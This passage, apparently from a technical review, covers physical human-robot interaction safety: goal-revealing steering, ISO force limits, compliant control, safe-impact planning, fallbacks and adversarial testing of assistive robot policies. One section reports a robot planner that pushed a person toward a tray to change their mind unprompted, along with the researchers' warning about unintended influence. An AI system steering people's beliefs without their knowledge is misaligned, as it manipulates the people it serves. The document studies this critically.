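A robot can also act so that the person's next movement reveals their goal. Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues (2026), in *Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition*, steer people towards "critical decision points", where people with different goals would do different things next. They score a situation s, after a history of actions H, by adding up the disagreement between every pair of goals:

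M(s, H) = Σ_{i<j} D(π_i(a | s, H), π_j(a | s, H))

Here π_i gives the probability of each action a for someone with goal i, and D measures how different two sets of probabilities are. If a person might be making a salad or a stew, the robot fetches the remaining ingredients that both dishes need. The person then has to put the kale in either the bowl or the pan, which reveals the dish. The planner looks four actions ahead and balances learning the person's goal against making progress on the task.

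In simulations of 30 recipes, with three trials each, the person and robot needed 18.7 steps on average if neither did anything unnecessary. The new method added 0.7 steps, compared with 7.0 for a method that sought as much information as possible and 11.0 for one that inferred the goal without steering the person. A version that ignored earlier actions added 9.5. The researchers also tested the method on a real arm with two recipes, with one of them playing the cook. It added one step for one recipe and three for the other, while the alternatives added seven to ten.

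Another test of the idea was a game of hide-and-seek between two small wheeled robots. The seeker came into view so that the hider would flee towards a decision point, then moved out of sight to see where it went next. In a real room, with a researcher steering the hider, the seeker caught it in 27 time steps on average. Random searching took 39 steps longer, and simply chasing the hider took 24 longer.

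Fetching a shared ingredient is a harmless way to learn someone's goal, but a robot arm that moves towards a person within reach to see which way they dodge might startle them into a worse position. The study did not measure how people reacted to being steered. The method also assumes that people take turns with the robot, make no mistakes, keep the same goal, and want something on the robot's list of possible goals.

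### When the robot changes the person

Steering people can also change what they believe or want. *Towards Modeling and Influencing the Dynamics of Human Learning* (Tian, Tomizuka and colleagues, 2023) examines how a robot's actions affect a person's model of the robot, such as how quickly they expect it to respond. The researchers treat this model as a state that changes with everything the person sees and does, and train a neural network to predict the changes. The robot can then choose actions partly for what they will teach the person.

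The researchers trained the network on 12 people and tested the robot with 10 others, who used hand gestures to guide an arm around four points on a table. The arm had a built-in bias in one direction. In the teaching condition, the robot blended its commands equally with the person's, and at first exaggerated the bias to make it easier to learn. People's commands were significantly closer to ideal with teaching than without it (p = 0.001), but people did not feel that they performed better (p = 0.689) or understood the arm better (p = 0.299).

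This was useful because the robot was teaching them something true. In a separate simulation, a person wanted to put an object in one of three trays, and the robot knew that only one had enough room. Its objective was to complete the task with little intervention and did not include changing the person's mind. But its planner predicted how people learn, so the robot pushed harder at the start to persuade the person to use the right tray. Tian and colleagues warn that a wrong model of how people learn could lead a robot to influence them in unintended ways. A wrong belief about the trays would also be dangerous, because the robot would steer the person towards the wrong tray. If the person gave in, their movements would look like evidence that the robot had been right.

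## What protects a person when contact happens anyway?

A robot may hit someone because it acted on a wrong guess or on a wrong answer to its question. How badly the person is hurt depends on the robot's speed and weight, how hard it keeps pushing, and whether the person can pull away. Designers can limit speed and force without knowing what the person wants, so these limits still work when the robot has misread the person.

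### What the industrial standard requires

The main international standard for installing industrial robots is ISO 10218-2, which ISO (2025) revised in February 2025. The new edition absorbs most of ISO/TS 15066, a 2016 specification for robots that share a workspace with people. It covers three ways of sharing a workspace. In hand-guided control, a person leads the robot. In speed and separation monitoring, the robot slows down or stops before a person can reach it. In power and force limiting, the robot may touch people, but only gently.

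A safe separation has to allow for how far both the person and the robot move before the robot stops. Suppose a person approaches at 1.6 m/s while a robot moves towards them at 0.5 m/s. The robot takes 0.1 s to react and then brakes evenly to a stop in 0.3 s. Before the robot stops, the person covers 0.64 m and the robot about 0.13 m, so the robot has to start reacting when they are still 0.77 m apart, plus a margin for measurement errors. Keeping this distance works wherever the person is going, but it rules out any task that involves touching them.

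For tasks with contact, *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (2026) explains that power and force limiting is now a mandatory part of the standard. The tables of contact limits are only guidance, because they are in an "informative" annex. The standard distinguishes quasi-static contact, where the robot traps part of the body, from transient contact, where the person can recoil. ISO also avoids the term "collaborative robot" because only a whole application can be shown to be safe. For example, the same arm may be harmless when it handles a box of tissues but dangerous when it handles a hot metal bolt.

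DGUV's *Collaborative robot systems* (2017), a guide from Germany's statutory accident insurers, lists the force limits that went into ISO/TS 15066. Some of them are:

| Body part | Trapped | Free to recoil |
|---|---|---|
| Face | 65 N | 65 N |
| Skull and forehead | 130 N | 130 N |
| Abdomen | 110 N | 220 N |
| Hands and fingers | 140 N | 280 N |
| Lower arms and wrists | 160 N | 320 N |

A robot has to meet separate limits on pressure and force. The pressure limits come from tests in which 100 volunteers reported when pressure became painful. Each limit is the third quartile of their thresholds, so about three-quarters of the volunteers felt pain at or below that pressure. The force limits come from a review of 180 published sources and are meant to prevent even minor injuries.

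Later measurements suggest some of the force limits are too high. Behrens and Elkmann (2019), in *From Head to Toe*, pressed blunt objects against volunteers until it hurt. Their preliminary thresholds for a trapped forearm were about 90 N on the muscle and 100 N on the bone, well below the 160 N limit. In a small pilot study, they also found that pain thresholds were higher than injury thresholds, so a person might be bruised before feeling pain. According to DGUV's *Medical/biomechanical requirements*, the standards committees have received the results of this line of research. Designers should therefore take limits from the current annex, not the 2016 figures used here.

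The ISO (2025) standard doesn't cover much of the closest contact between people and robots. It excludes healthcare, aids for people with physical impairments, household robots, and lifting people, which leaves out robots that feed or dress someone at home. It also assumes that the people nearby are working adults, but a force that an assembly worker barely notices could injure a frail person.

### A wrong goal inside the forearm

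Suppose a person is resting their forearm on a table, and a robot has inferred the wrong goal, so its target is 10 cm inside the forearm. Under impedance control, the arm behaves like a spring attached to its target. Once it has come to rest against the person, it pushes with a force of

F = K × Δx

where K is the stiffness and Δx is the distance the arm still has to go.

| | K = 300 N/m | K = 2,000 N/m |
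|---|---|---|
| Force on the forearm at rest | 30 N | 200 N |
| Share of the 160 N limit | 19% | 125% |
| Energy stored in the virtual spring | 1.5 J | 10 J |
| Distance that an unexpected 10 N moves the arm off its path | 3.3 cm | 0.5 cm |

The softer arm stays well within the limit, while the stiffer one exceeds it. The flesh gives by a few millimetres, which reduces both forces slightly. With this error, the stiffness can be at most 1,600 N/m to meet the 160 N limit, or 900 N/m to meet Behrens and Elkmann's lower threshold of 90 N.

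The softer arm follows its path less accurately because a spring pushes back only after something has stretched it. If a part weighs 1 kg more than the value set in the controller, the extra 10 N makes the soft arm sag by 3.3 cm. The arm could then miss its target hole or touch somebody it would otherwise have cleared. Zhang, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning for Contact-Rich Robot Tasks*, describe this as a direct conflict between following a position and controlling a force. They note that many learning systems therefore choose a target position, force or stiffness and leave the motor torques to a conventional controller.

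One compromise is to cap the force. An arm with a stiffness of 2,000 N/m and a cap of 60 N is precise for errors up to 3 cm, but pushes with at most 60 N at rest. Another is to vary the stiffness, which works only if the robot can detect when it needs to be soft.

The energy stored in the spring is a separate danger. If the person pulls their forearm away, the spring throws the robot arm towards its target. Without damping, 10 J would accelerate a 10 kg arm to 1.4 m/s, and 1.5 J would accelerate it to 0.55 m/s. Zhang and colleagues describe "energy tanks", which prevent this sudden acceleration by limiting the energy available to the controller.

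A low force can still injure someone if it acts on a small area. If the soft arm holds a tool with a 0.1 cm² tip, its 30 N force produces a pressure of 300 N/cm², well above the forearm limit of 180 to 190 N/cm². Rounded edges and padding protect the person whatever the robot's software does.

### The first few milliseconds

Soft control does less to reduce the initial blow, because the arm's own mass is already moving. The usual calculation treats the body part as a spring of stiffness k, which has to absorb the energy of the collision:

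½ μ v² ≤ F² / 2k, so v ≤ F / √(μk)

Here v is the speed at which the robot and the body part approach each other, F is the force limit, and μ = 1/(1/m_R + 1/m_H) combines their masses. For measurements on the forearm, DGUV recommends a spring of 40 N/mm. If the moving part of the robot has a mass of 10 kg and the forearm 2 kg, μ is 1.67 kg, and the 320 N limit for a free forearm allows 1.24 m/s. If the forearm is pinned to a table, it can't move with the blow, so μ rises to 10 kg. The speed must then be no more than 0.25 m/s to keep even the first force peak below 160 N.

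A robot arm's effective mass in a collision also changes as the arm moves. *Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (2026), a review of safety constraints, compares the fixed robot mass in the ISO calculation with one that depends on the arm's posture and the direction of contact. The fixed mass gives a single speed limit for each body region, while the variable mass gives a limit that changes during the movement.

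Many robots also detect contact by comparing the measured force or joint torque with what their model predicts, and react if the difference is too large. This takes time, and an arm that keeps moving at 0.25 m/s into a pinned forearm with a stiffness of 40 N/mm presses with 160 N after only 16 milliseconds. DGUV therefore says that robots with force monitoring normally need a monitored speed limit too. A lower detection threshold gives the robot more time to react but causes more false alarms, especially when its load varies.

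### Planning for harmless contact

A planner that treats every contact as a failure can't dress someone, because the sleeve has to stay close to their arm. Li, Figueroa and colleagues (2021), in *Provably Safe and Efficient Motion Planning with Uncertain Human Dynamics*, instead count a movement as safe if it either avoids a collision or makes only a safe impact. They measure an impact by

Ω = (1 + e) ‖v_R − v_H‖ / (1/m_R + 1/m_H)

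where v_R and v_H are the velocities of the robot and the person's hand, and e runs from 0 for no bounce to 1 for a perfect bounce. The planner keeps Ω below a chosen limit wherever a collision is possible. The robot can therefore touch a moving hand safely if it moves along with it.

Although Li and colleagues call Ω a force, the formula gives an impulse, which is force multiplied by time, so it can't be compared directly with the ISO limits. With the masses above and no bounce, their limit of 1 for dressing allows an approach speed of up to 0.6 m/s. The spring calculation gives a peak force of about 155 N at that speed, which is within the limit for a free forearm. But Ω covers only the moment of impact. A robot arm that touches someone slowly and then keeps pushing with 200 N has an Ω close to zero, so the robot also needs soft control or a force cap.

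The planner has to predict where the hand will be and how fast it will be moving. Li and colleagues assume that its next position depends only on its current position and the robot's:

p_H(t+1) = p_H(t) + g(p_H(t), p_R(t))

The robot doesn't know the function g, so it learns it with a Gaussian process, a statistical method that fits a curve to data and estimates the uncertainty at every point. Using a band that extends κ standard deviations on each side of the curve, the robot calculates regions that should contain the hand's position and velocity at each future step. (Li and colleagues write κ as β, but it is unrelated to model confidence.) At every step, the robot must either stay outside the position region or keep Ω within its limit for every velocity in the velocity region.

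As with SARA shield, each plan ends in a stop, which the robot carries out if it can't find a new plan in time. Li and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions,

P(the person is safe at every step) ≥ 1 − δ

where δ is a chosen failure rate. This covers the whole run, however long it lasts, whereas with a separate guarantee for each step, the small risks would add up. The stronger guarantee is possible because the band either contains the whole of g or it doesn't. If it does, none of the predictions based on it can miss.

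The guarantee depends on three assumptions. The person's behaviour must be smooth, even during a collision, which Li and colleagues consider realistic if the robot moves slowly and is compliant. Holding still must always be safe. And the person must always make the same movement when their hand and the robot are in the same positions.

This last assumption fails if the person's goal can change. From the same starting point, someone at the bench might reach for A one time and B another. A Gaussian process with fixed settings would treat the difference as measurement noise and predict a path between the two. More data would narrow the band around that wrong prediction. The method therefore handles uncertainty about how a person moves, but not about which goal they have.

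In simulations of five environments, the robot and a person each moved to a goal on a flat surface. The person ignored the robot, moved towards it or moved away from it. None of the planners, including one that only avoided collisions, caused an unsafe collision. The planners that allowed safe impacts took longer to compute each plan, but they needed significantly fewer steps to reach the goal (p < 0.001). A higher limit on Ω reduced the number of steps further.

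The researchers then had a real robot arm pull a sleeveless jacket onto one person's arm. The robot began with only 16 data points, recorded while she dressed herself and the robot stood still. The gripper had to stay within a set distance of her arm to keep the armhole from pulling.

| Maximum distance from the arm | Time when allowing safe impacts | Time when only avoiding collisions |
|---|---|---|
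| 8 cm | 29.3 s | 223.5 s |
| 8.5 cm | 23.2 s | 87.0 s |
| 9 cm | 22.6 s | 25.8 s |

A difference of half a centimetre greatly affected the planner that only avoided collisions. At 8 cm, it had to collect far more data before its predictions were precise enough for the gripper to fit between the arm and the limit. At 9 cm, allowing contact had almost no advantage left.

These times are from a case study with one person, whose fist was already in the armhole and whose elbow was assumed to stay straight. The researchers also fixed κ at 2 because the value required by the theory made the robot too cautious to finish its tasks, so the proof doesn't cover these experiments. They still show that a robot can be much faster if it is allowed to touch the person gently.

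### When stopping is the wrong response

Li and colleagues' robot, like many others, stops when it has no safe plan. This works well when the robot and the person are apart, but holding still during contact can make things worse.

If the stiff arm in the forearm example holds its position after pinning the person, it keeps pushing with up to 200 N. If its brakes lock, the person may not be able to get free. DGUV therefore requires a way to free a trapped person, such as a switch that releases the brakes. But an arm above the person could drop onto them when the brakes release unless something supports its weight.

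A robot that holds a limb has a similar problem, because a stationary gripper inside a sleeve anchors the person's arm, which is dangerous if they start to fall. Li and colleagues mention gravity compensation as another possible fallback, in which the motors carry only the robot's own weight, so the person can move the robot almost freely. This suits dressing, but a robot helping someone out of a chair would drop them if it did the same. It needs to keep supporting them and lower them slowly to the seat.

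If a robot stops suddenly while carrying a table with a person, the table becomes an obstacle. Someone walking at 0.6 m/s covers 12 cm in the 0.2 seconds it might take them to react. If the robot's grip has a stiffness of 2,000 N/m, the force on the table rises by 240 N in that time, compared with 36 N at 300 N/m. Letting go would be worse, since the person would suddenly be holding the whole load. A better fallback might be for the robot to slow down gradually, keep its grip soft horizontally, and continue holding the table up.

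Humanoids also have to keep their balance. A factory arm is bolted to the floor, but a humanoid needs continuous control even to stand still, so if it cuts its power it falls over, perhaps onto the person. Cardona and colleagues call it a significant challenge to keep the whole body balanced while yielding to a person's forces. One common type of controller strictly prioritises balance, foot contact and motor limits, and lets the robot yield to a push only as far as those allow. A humanoid's hand may therefore give way easily when pushed, then stiffen once the robot's balance is at risk. Another type weighs all these aims against each other, which gives smoother behaviour. The review recommends that critical safety requirements stay fixed limits in such a controller, so that other aims can't outweigh them.

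A single mathematical proof of safety often doesn't hold when the type of contact changes. Zhang and colleagues explain that the equations of motion change abruptly when a robot goes from moving freely to hitting, sticking or sliding. A fallback that is safe while the robot moves freely therefore needs a separate check for each kind of contact.

### Acting only when the worst likely outcome is safe

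In October 2026, Pagliarani, Stölzle and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction*, proposed a rule for deciding when a robot needs its fallback. They define a safety margin for contact force:

ρ = 1 − F / F_max

The margin is 1 with no contact, 0 at the limit and negative above it. In the forearm example, the soft arm has a margin of 1 − 30/160 = 0.81 and the stiff arm −0.25. Before each action, the robot predicts a lower bound for the margin, set so that the actual minimum should fall below it in at most a fraction α of validation trials. The robot may act if this bound is positive, and it uses its fallback if no available action has a positive bound.

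Like the cut-off for unlikely intentions, α determines which bad cases the robot considers. Suppose the robot estimates a 5% chance that its target lies inside the person's forearm, and α is 1%. The stiff arm's lower bound is then −0.25, so it isn't allowed to act. The soft arm's lower bound is 0.81, so it can act even though the robot's guess might be wrong.

Overconfidence can make this rule fail too, so Pagliarani and colleagues want designers to check the robot's confidence against observed results, including trials with blocked views, sensor noise and conditions outside the training data. They also point out that guarantees for compliant controllers usually concern stability or energy and don't show that contact forces stay below an injury limit; a robot may be provably stable and still press on someone with 200 N.

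The researchers haven't tested the proposed framework on a robot, and it leaves the choice of fallback to the designer. If the robot is already holding someone up, every option may have a negative margin, including the fallback. The robot then has to choose the least harmful option, which the rule doesn't cover.

### Humanoids without barriers

In September 2026, Agility Robotics unveiled Digit 5, a legged humanoid for factories and warehouses. According to Claims Journal's *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (2026), the company designed it to work close to people without the physical barriers that earlier versions needed. Agility says the robot detects people nearby, signals before it moves, and can stop or sit down to avoid a collision. Sitting is a sensible fallback for a robot that can fall over, but it takes time and floor space, and it may not help someone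 already in contact with the robot or its load.

These are the company's statements about its design. The article gives no results from tests with people, such as how often Digit 5 fails to detect someone, how quickly it sits down, or how hard it hits if it falls. According to the article, legged humanoids are less predictable near people than wheeled ones and pose a greater risk. Agility has logged more than 65,000 hours of operation at customers' sites, but its earlier robots had to work behind barriers, so those hours provide little evidence of how safe Digit 5 is within reach of a person.

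## Can training make a robot tolerant of unexpected people, and how is that tested?

Limits on speed and force reduce the harm a robot does after it misreads someone. Training might prevent some misreadings, if the robot could practise with enough different people. Many newer robots run on a policy, a neural network that turns what the robot senses into its next movement. A policy needs a lot of practice, and an untrained robot could hurt a real person, so researchers often use simulated people. The robot then has to cope with real people who move differently from the simulated ones.

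### Practising with one simulated person

*Quantifying Assistive Robustness Via the Natural-Adversarial Frontier* (He, Erickson and colleagues, 2023) simulates a robot arm that scratches an itch on a seated person's arm. Only the person knows where the itch is, so the robot must infer this from how they move. The robot succeeds if it keeps meaningful contact with the itch for a quarter of a 15-second trial. The researchers first trained a simulated person and a robot together, giving both the same reward for scratching the itch and the same penalty for contact elsewhere. They then froze the simulated person's behaviour and trained new robots to assist it. The new robots succeeded nearly 100% of the time.

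That result may not carry over to other people, because two networks that learn together can develop behaviours that work only with each other. For example, the simulated person might always turn their wrist outwards when the itch is on the forearm, and the robot would learn to rely on that turn. A real person with the same itch might hold out their arm instead. The robot was not trained on this, so its network could produce almost any movement. The person then reacts to that movement, which takes both further from anything in the training. In tests, extending an arm was enough to send one robot into an unstable rotating motion.

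He, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022) warn in *Learning Representations that Enable Generalization in Assistive Tasks* that a robot can do very badly when cooperating if it assumes a perfect partner but works with an ordinary one. In a competitive game where one side's gain is the other's loss, by contrast, a strategy that holds up against a perfect opponent does at least as well against a weaker one.

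### Practising with a population

The obvious remedy is to train the robot with a population of simulated people who differ in where they itch, how much they move, or how their bodies are built. The 2022 study combines this with a method called PALM, in which the robot builds a compact description of its partner as they work together. At each moment:

1. An encoder network takes the last four time steps of the robot's observations and the person's movements, and compresses them into four numbers, z.
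2. A decoder network predicts the person's next movement from z.
3. The robot's policy chooses an action from z and its current observation.

The encoder and decoder learn by minimising

‖D(z) − a_next‖² + c × KL(distribution of z ‖ standard bell curve)

where D(z) is the predicted movement, a_next is the movement the person actually makes, and c is a constant. If z predicts what somebody does next, it probably contains what the robot needs to know about them, such as where they itch. The second term discourages the encoder from scattering similar people across distant values of z. Since the formula needs only the person's movements and no reward, the robot can go on training the two networks with a new person.

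The researchers first tried this in a simple task where a robot has to push a person towards a target only the person knows. When the robot touches them, they push back at a right angle to the target's direction. PALM arranged the simulated people in a ring by the direction of their targets, without being given those directions. The researchers then trained it on 36 simulated people whose targets covered three-quarters of the circle and tested it on 12 from the missing quarter. On a scale where a robot that knows the target scores 1, PALM scored 0.72 with the training group and 0.38 with the new people, which rose to 0.43 after further training on the new people's movements. A policy with a similar memory but no compact description scored 0.62 with the training group and 0.27 with the new people.

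PALM therefore did better with unfamiliar people than the alternative, but it still lost almost half its score when they came from a gap in the population. In the itch-scratching task, scores were also lower when the population was more varied. PALM's normalised score with the people it had trained on fell from 0.75 in the narrowest of three populations to 0.34 in the widest, and its score with new people fell from 0.48 to 0.25. Further training on the new people's movements added no more than 0.03. Part of the decline may be because the task was harder, since people in the widest population also differed in how active they were.

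The encoder produces a z for everyone, even a person unlike anyone in the population. A large error in predicting that person's movements could serve as a warning, much as a low β does, but PALM uses the error only to improve its description of the person. He and colleagues concede that PALM would probably fail with someone who acted against it, because it has no safe fallback.

All the people in those tests were simulated. In *GenPHRI*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained policies on 1,000 simulated demonstrations with 100 simulated bodies, then tested them on 12 real people. The robot wiped people's backs and legs with a towel and scratched their forearms, and the researchers counted how many small targets on the body it reached.

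| Task | Targets reached in simulation | Targets reached on real people |
|---|---|---|
| Wiping back and legs | 86% | 80% |
| Scratching, arm still | 92% | 79% |
| Scratching, arm moves once | 92% | 63% |

Training on many simulated bodies transferred fairly well to real people who kept still, but less well to people who moved, probably because the simulated people had not moved during training. The simulated test was also easier than the test with participants. The simulated arm moved only 2 to 3 cm, whereas participants chose how far to move. In simulation, a target counted as reached if the tool came within 2 cm, but on a real forearm the tool had to touch it. The participants were 22 years old on average, so the results may not apply to the older or disabled people who most need such help.

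### An adversary that has to move naturally

A designer can't think of everything a person might do, but a computer can search for behaviour that makes the robot fail. Without restrictions, this search is too easy. A simulated person who thrashes about will defeat almost any robot, and the designer learns little from it. The 2023 study therefore introduced RIGID, which trains an adversarial simulated person to make the robot fail while still moving naturally. The adversary maximises

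−R − λD

where R is the robot's total reward and D measures how far the adversary's movements depart from those of the original simulated person. The parameter λ sets the price of moving unnaturally.

For example, suppose the adversary can choose among three ways of moving (the numbers are illustrative):

| Movement | R | D | −R − λD at λ = 0 | at λ = 4 | at λ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 10 | 0 | −10 | −10 | −10 |
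| Slightly unusual reach | 4 | 1 | −4 | −8 | −14 |
| Thrashing | −5 | 5 | 5 | −15 | −45 |

The adversary thrashes at λ = 0 and moves normally at λ = 10. At λ = 4 it makes a slightly unusual reach. This is the most useful result for a designer because a real person might reach the same way and the robot handles it badly.

RIGID estimates D with a discriminator, a network that learns to tell the adversary's movements from the original person's. The original recordings total only 10 minutes of interaction. The adversary and the discriminator take turns training, so the discriminator has to improve as the adversary becomes harder to detect.

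RIGID repeats this for many values of λ between 0.00001 and 10, adding more wherever a small change in λ greatly changes naturalness. It trained 54 adversaries for each robot, which took 648 hours of processor-core time. RIGID plots each adversary as a point on a graph. The horizontal axis shows naturalness, the probability that the discriminator classifies the adversary's movements as the original person's. The vertical axis shows how badly the robot did, from 0 to 1. The outermost points form a frontier, which shows the worst failure RIGID found at each level of naturalness. The area under the frontier measures the robot's fragility.

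The robots that had succeeded nearly every time with their training partner often failed with adversaries whose naturalness was between 0.4 and 0.8. In some failures, the robot hit the simulated person's head.

### Does the frontier match real people?

He and colleagues compared the frontiers of two robots with the behaviour of real people in virtual reality. Eight novices watched a few successful trials and then worked with each simulated robot in their own way. A researcher, acting as an expert attacker, tried to provoke collisions with the robots. All the behaviour, including the attacker's, fell below the frontier, so RIGID had found failures at least as bad and as natural. The attacker also found it easier to cause failures in the robot with the larger area under its frontier.

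This supports the ranking of the two robots, but it doesn't show that RIGID finds every serious failure. One attacker and eight novices cover a small part of what people do. A search that replaced the discriminator with a different measure of naturalness found some failures that the original had missed.

Another 15 novices helped check whether the naturalness scores made sense. They saw pairs of movements with similar scores, one from RIGID and one from a real user, and chose the one that looked more like the reference. They saw little difference. However, they compared still images, and the discriminator scores each moment separately, so neither would detect a movement that passes through ordinary positions in an unusual order, such as starting to reach and then suddenly pulling back.

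The researchers then compared four ways of training. Population training paired one robot with three simulated people, and PALM used people whose itches could be anywhere on both arms. Retraining used the adversaries that had done the most damage at a naturalness between 0.2 and 0.8 as the robot's partners in 15% of further practice.

| Training | Area under the frontier (lower is better) | Success with ordinary simulated people |
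|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, one simulated person | 0.630 | 1.0 |
| Population | 0.584 | 0.83 |
| PALM | 0.668 | 0.95 |
| Retraining on RIGID's failures | 0.473 | 1.0 |

According to the paper's text, existing robustness methods improved the area, but in this table PALM did worse than ordinary training. Population training reduced the area by only 7%, and the robot then failed about one in six ordinary trials. Retraining reduced the area by 25% without lowering the success rate.

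The comparison favored the retrained robot, because RIGID generated the adversaries for both its training and its test. RIGID trains new adversaries against each robot, so the retrained robot faced different ones in the test. But both sets came from the same kind of search, started from the same simulated person and used the same definition of natural movement. Testing all four robots on failures from another source would be fairer. The search is also partly random, so the gap of 0.038 between PALM and ordinary training may be due to chance.

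The area can also hide where a robot fails. Suppose one robot fails completely against movements with a naturalness below 0.5 and never above that. Another fails half as badly at every level, even against perfectly natural movements. Both have an area of 0.5, but most people would be safer with the first. The researchers therefore recommend looking at the whole curve.

RIGID's biggest weakness is that it defines "natural" behavior as similar to that of one simulated person. A tremor or a spasm would count as unnatural, even though a care robot might encounter them every day. The researchers point out that recordings of real people could replace the simulated ones, but the recordings would need to include the people the robot will serve, or RIGID would treat those people's ordinary movements as unlikely.

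### Structured and black-box models of people

Training can also fit an explicit model of the human, and the designer must decide how much structure to build into it. *On the Utility of Model Learning in HRI* (Swamy, Schulz and colleagues, 2019) compared two kinds of model in a driving simulation. The structured model assumes that a driver maximises a weighted sum of features, such as forward progress and distance from other cars, and learns the weights from data. The black-box model is a neural network that learns to predict the driver's movements without this assumption.

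In the simulation, two trucks blocked the robot car's lane and the lane to its right. Its best move was to merge left in front of another driver, who would slow down to make room. When the driver behaved as the structured model assumed, a robot using that model merged successfully almost from the start. A robot using the black-box model let the driver pass first. More data from its own driving did not help, because it never tried to merge and so never saw the driver make room. It matched the structured model only when trained on data from a robot that already drove optimally, and it needed about ten times as much data.

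The researchers then changed the simulated driver in eight ways. Some versions had blind spots or planned only one step ahead, others panicked when a car came close behind, and an aggressive one tried to stay in front of the robot. The robot with the structured model earned at least as much reward as the one with the black-box model, even though the structured model's assumptions were now wrong. The structured model also transferred better when they trained both models on the original driver and tested them on the altered ones.

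With the aggressive driver, though, the structured model did well partly by accident. It wrongly predicted that the driver would slow down, so the robot cut in. This earned more reward over the whole drive because the error compensated for a planner that looked only a short way ahead. A robot arm that reached across a workbench because it wrongly expected a person to give way might hit them. Swamy and colleagues expect a black-box model to do better on average, given enough data from the right situations. Collecting that data may require the robot to approach people in ways that aren't yet safe, which is a good reason to build in some structure at first.

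### Policies that infer when to help

Robot learning has since moved towards black-box methods. A vision-language-action policy is a large neural network that takes camera images and a written instruction and produces movements. In *Learning to Assist* (June 2026), Xu, Li and colleagues trained such policies on 100 demonstrations of a person and a teleoperated robot assembling something together. The robot had to work out from the images which tool the person needed and when to hand it over, without an explicit human model or a list of intentions.

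One network learned to help with a small chair only if the person assembled the parts in one of two orders, although both were equally common in the training data. It completed half the trials. A version of π0.5, a model already trained on many other robot tasks, completed all the trials.

Even this model sometimes handed over a tool before the person was ready. The researchers traced this to how these policies plan. From each set of images, the network produces a chunk of 16 movements covering 1.6 seconds of demonstration. If the person in a demonstration holds out a hand one second after an image, the chunk for that image begins with waiting and ends with the handover. The robot therefore learns to start a handover from images in which the person hasn't asked for one. Xu and colleagues call this action leakage.

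A robot can reduce the problem by carrying out only the first few movements of each chunk before it looks again, but this makes it hesitant. The researchers instead steer the policy. The robot generates 16 possible chunks, favours those that keep it near places where it waited in the demonstrations, and pulls its planned positions towards the nearest of those places. In five-minute tests with an idle person, a robot carrying out 12 movements at a time started an average of seven premature handovers without steering and none with it, though each average came from only two tests. It took 0.40 seconds to react to a person who was ready with steering, and 0.29 seconds without.

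In a study with 16 people who built a radio, researchers compared a robot that carried out 4 movements at a time with a steered one that carried out 12. The steered robot finished sooner and needed fewer resets, and 11 people preferred it. But it made more small mistakes, such as having to grasp an object again, and it bumped people's hands eight times, compared with once for the other robot. The researchers attribute the collisions to slower reactions. Steering made it practical to carry out 12 movements at a time, but these take 0.8 seconds at the speed used in the study. A hand moving at 1.6 m/s could travel 1.3 m in that time, compared with 0.4 m during 4 movements.

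Earlier trials of the chair task had produced no handover collisions. Those trials used a different task and 8 movements at a time, so the comparison isn't exact, but a robot that has caused no collisions with a few testers may still collide with someone in a wider group.

People who interfere with the robot are even harder to handle. *HRIBench* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested three policies, including a version of π0.5, with simulated people in three roles. The best policy succeeded in 53% of trials when the person gave instructions by gesture or demonstration, and in 50% when the person and robot worked together. When the person intruded on the robot's work, every policy succeeded in only 10% of trials, despite training on 50 examples of each task. The policies followed the right order of steps but failed to give way, keep clear of the person or recover afterwards. The best safety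 score fell from 1.00 with collaborators to 0.74 with intruders.

More simulated practice helped in a small test with a real arm. Adding it to 20 real demonstrations per task raised one policy's success rate on three tasks from 10% to 43%, though the robot still failed more than half the time.

### Searching rooms as well as people

RIGID varies the person's movements but not the surroundings, and a robot may fail because of where things are. *Algorithmic Scenario Generation as Quality Diversity Optimization* (Nikolaidis, 2024) gives the example of a robot that helps people steam vegetables. It does well in a user study, then goes to a home where the stove is far from the sink. As it stretches towards the stove with a pot of boiling water, its motors reach their limits and it drops the pot.

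Fontaine and Nikolaidis (2020), in *A Quality Diversity Approach to Automatically Generating Human-Robot Interaction Scenarios*, searched for such cases by varying the room and the person together. They tested a robot arm that infers which of two bottles a joystick user wants and helps them reach it. Their search uses a grid, with the distance between the bottles on one axis and the user's β on the other. It works as follows:

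1. Generate 100 random scenarios, simulate them, and place each in the matching cell of the grid.
2. Pick a stored scenario at random, move the bottles or change the user's path slightly, and simulate the result.
3. Store the new scenario if its cell is empty or if the robot takes longer to finish than in the scenario already there.
4. Repeat until the search has simulated 10,000 scenarios.

The search produces a map of the worst case found for each combination of room and user. It covered 63% of these combinations on average, compared with 22% for random sampling. Almost any random disturbance makes a user look erratic, so random sampling rarely tested people who steered well.

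The most surprising failure occurred with those good users. If one bottle stood closely behind the other and the user wanted the one at the back, the arm got stuck at the front bottle, even though the user steered almost perfectly. The robot's cost function gave a large bonus for being near an object, so as the arm passed the front bottle, the robot assigned a high probability to that bottle being the target. The simulated user's commands were too weak to overcome this. A real user could free the arm by pushing the joystick as far as it would go, but would have to work against the robot. Belsare and colleagues later saw people struggle in this way when their target was missing from the robot's list, whereas here the target was on it. The researchers who ran the simulations also reproduced some of the failures on a real arm.

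Longer tasks make this search slow, because each simulation can take minutes. Bhatt, Nemlekar and colleagues (2023), in *Surrogate Assisted Generation of Human-Robot Interaction Scenarios*, trained a network to predict a scenario's outcome so that the search could discard unpromising scenarios without simulating them. They applied this method to a task in which a robot and a person work on the same three objects at the same time in a shared workspace.

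In one of the failures, the robot's rule was to go to the nearest object that the person didn't want, which was the second of three objects if the person wanted the first or third. For example, the robot might give the objects probabilities of 30%, 40% and 30% when the person wants the second. By its estimate, there would be a 60% chance that the person wanted one of the others, so it would head for the second and get in their way. A test of the inference alone would miss this failure, because the robot correctly identified the most likely goal and the fault was in how the planner used the probabilities.

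The researchers recreated four scenarios on a real robot arm with a person who copied the simulated movements. This shows that the failures can happen, but not how often. The search is designed to find failures, so neither the share of the grid that contains them nor the area under RIGID's frontier is a failure rate. The two searches on shared tasks also targeted long completion times. A designer concerned about injuries would have to score scenarios by distance or contact force instead, and might find quite different failures.

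### What a test should report

Researchers should first report who took part in a test, including their age, strength, range of movement and experience with robots. They should also say whether participants knew what the robot would do and whether any had helped develop it. A hospital can learn very little from a test on students if the robot is meant for people with tremors.

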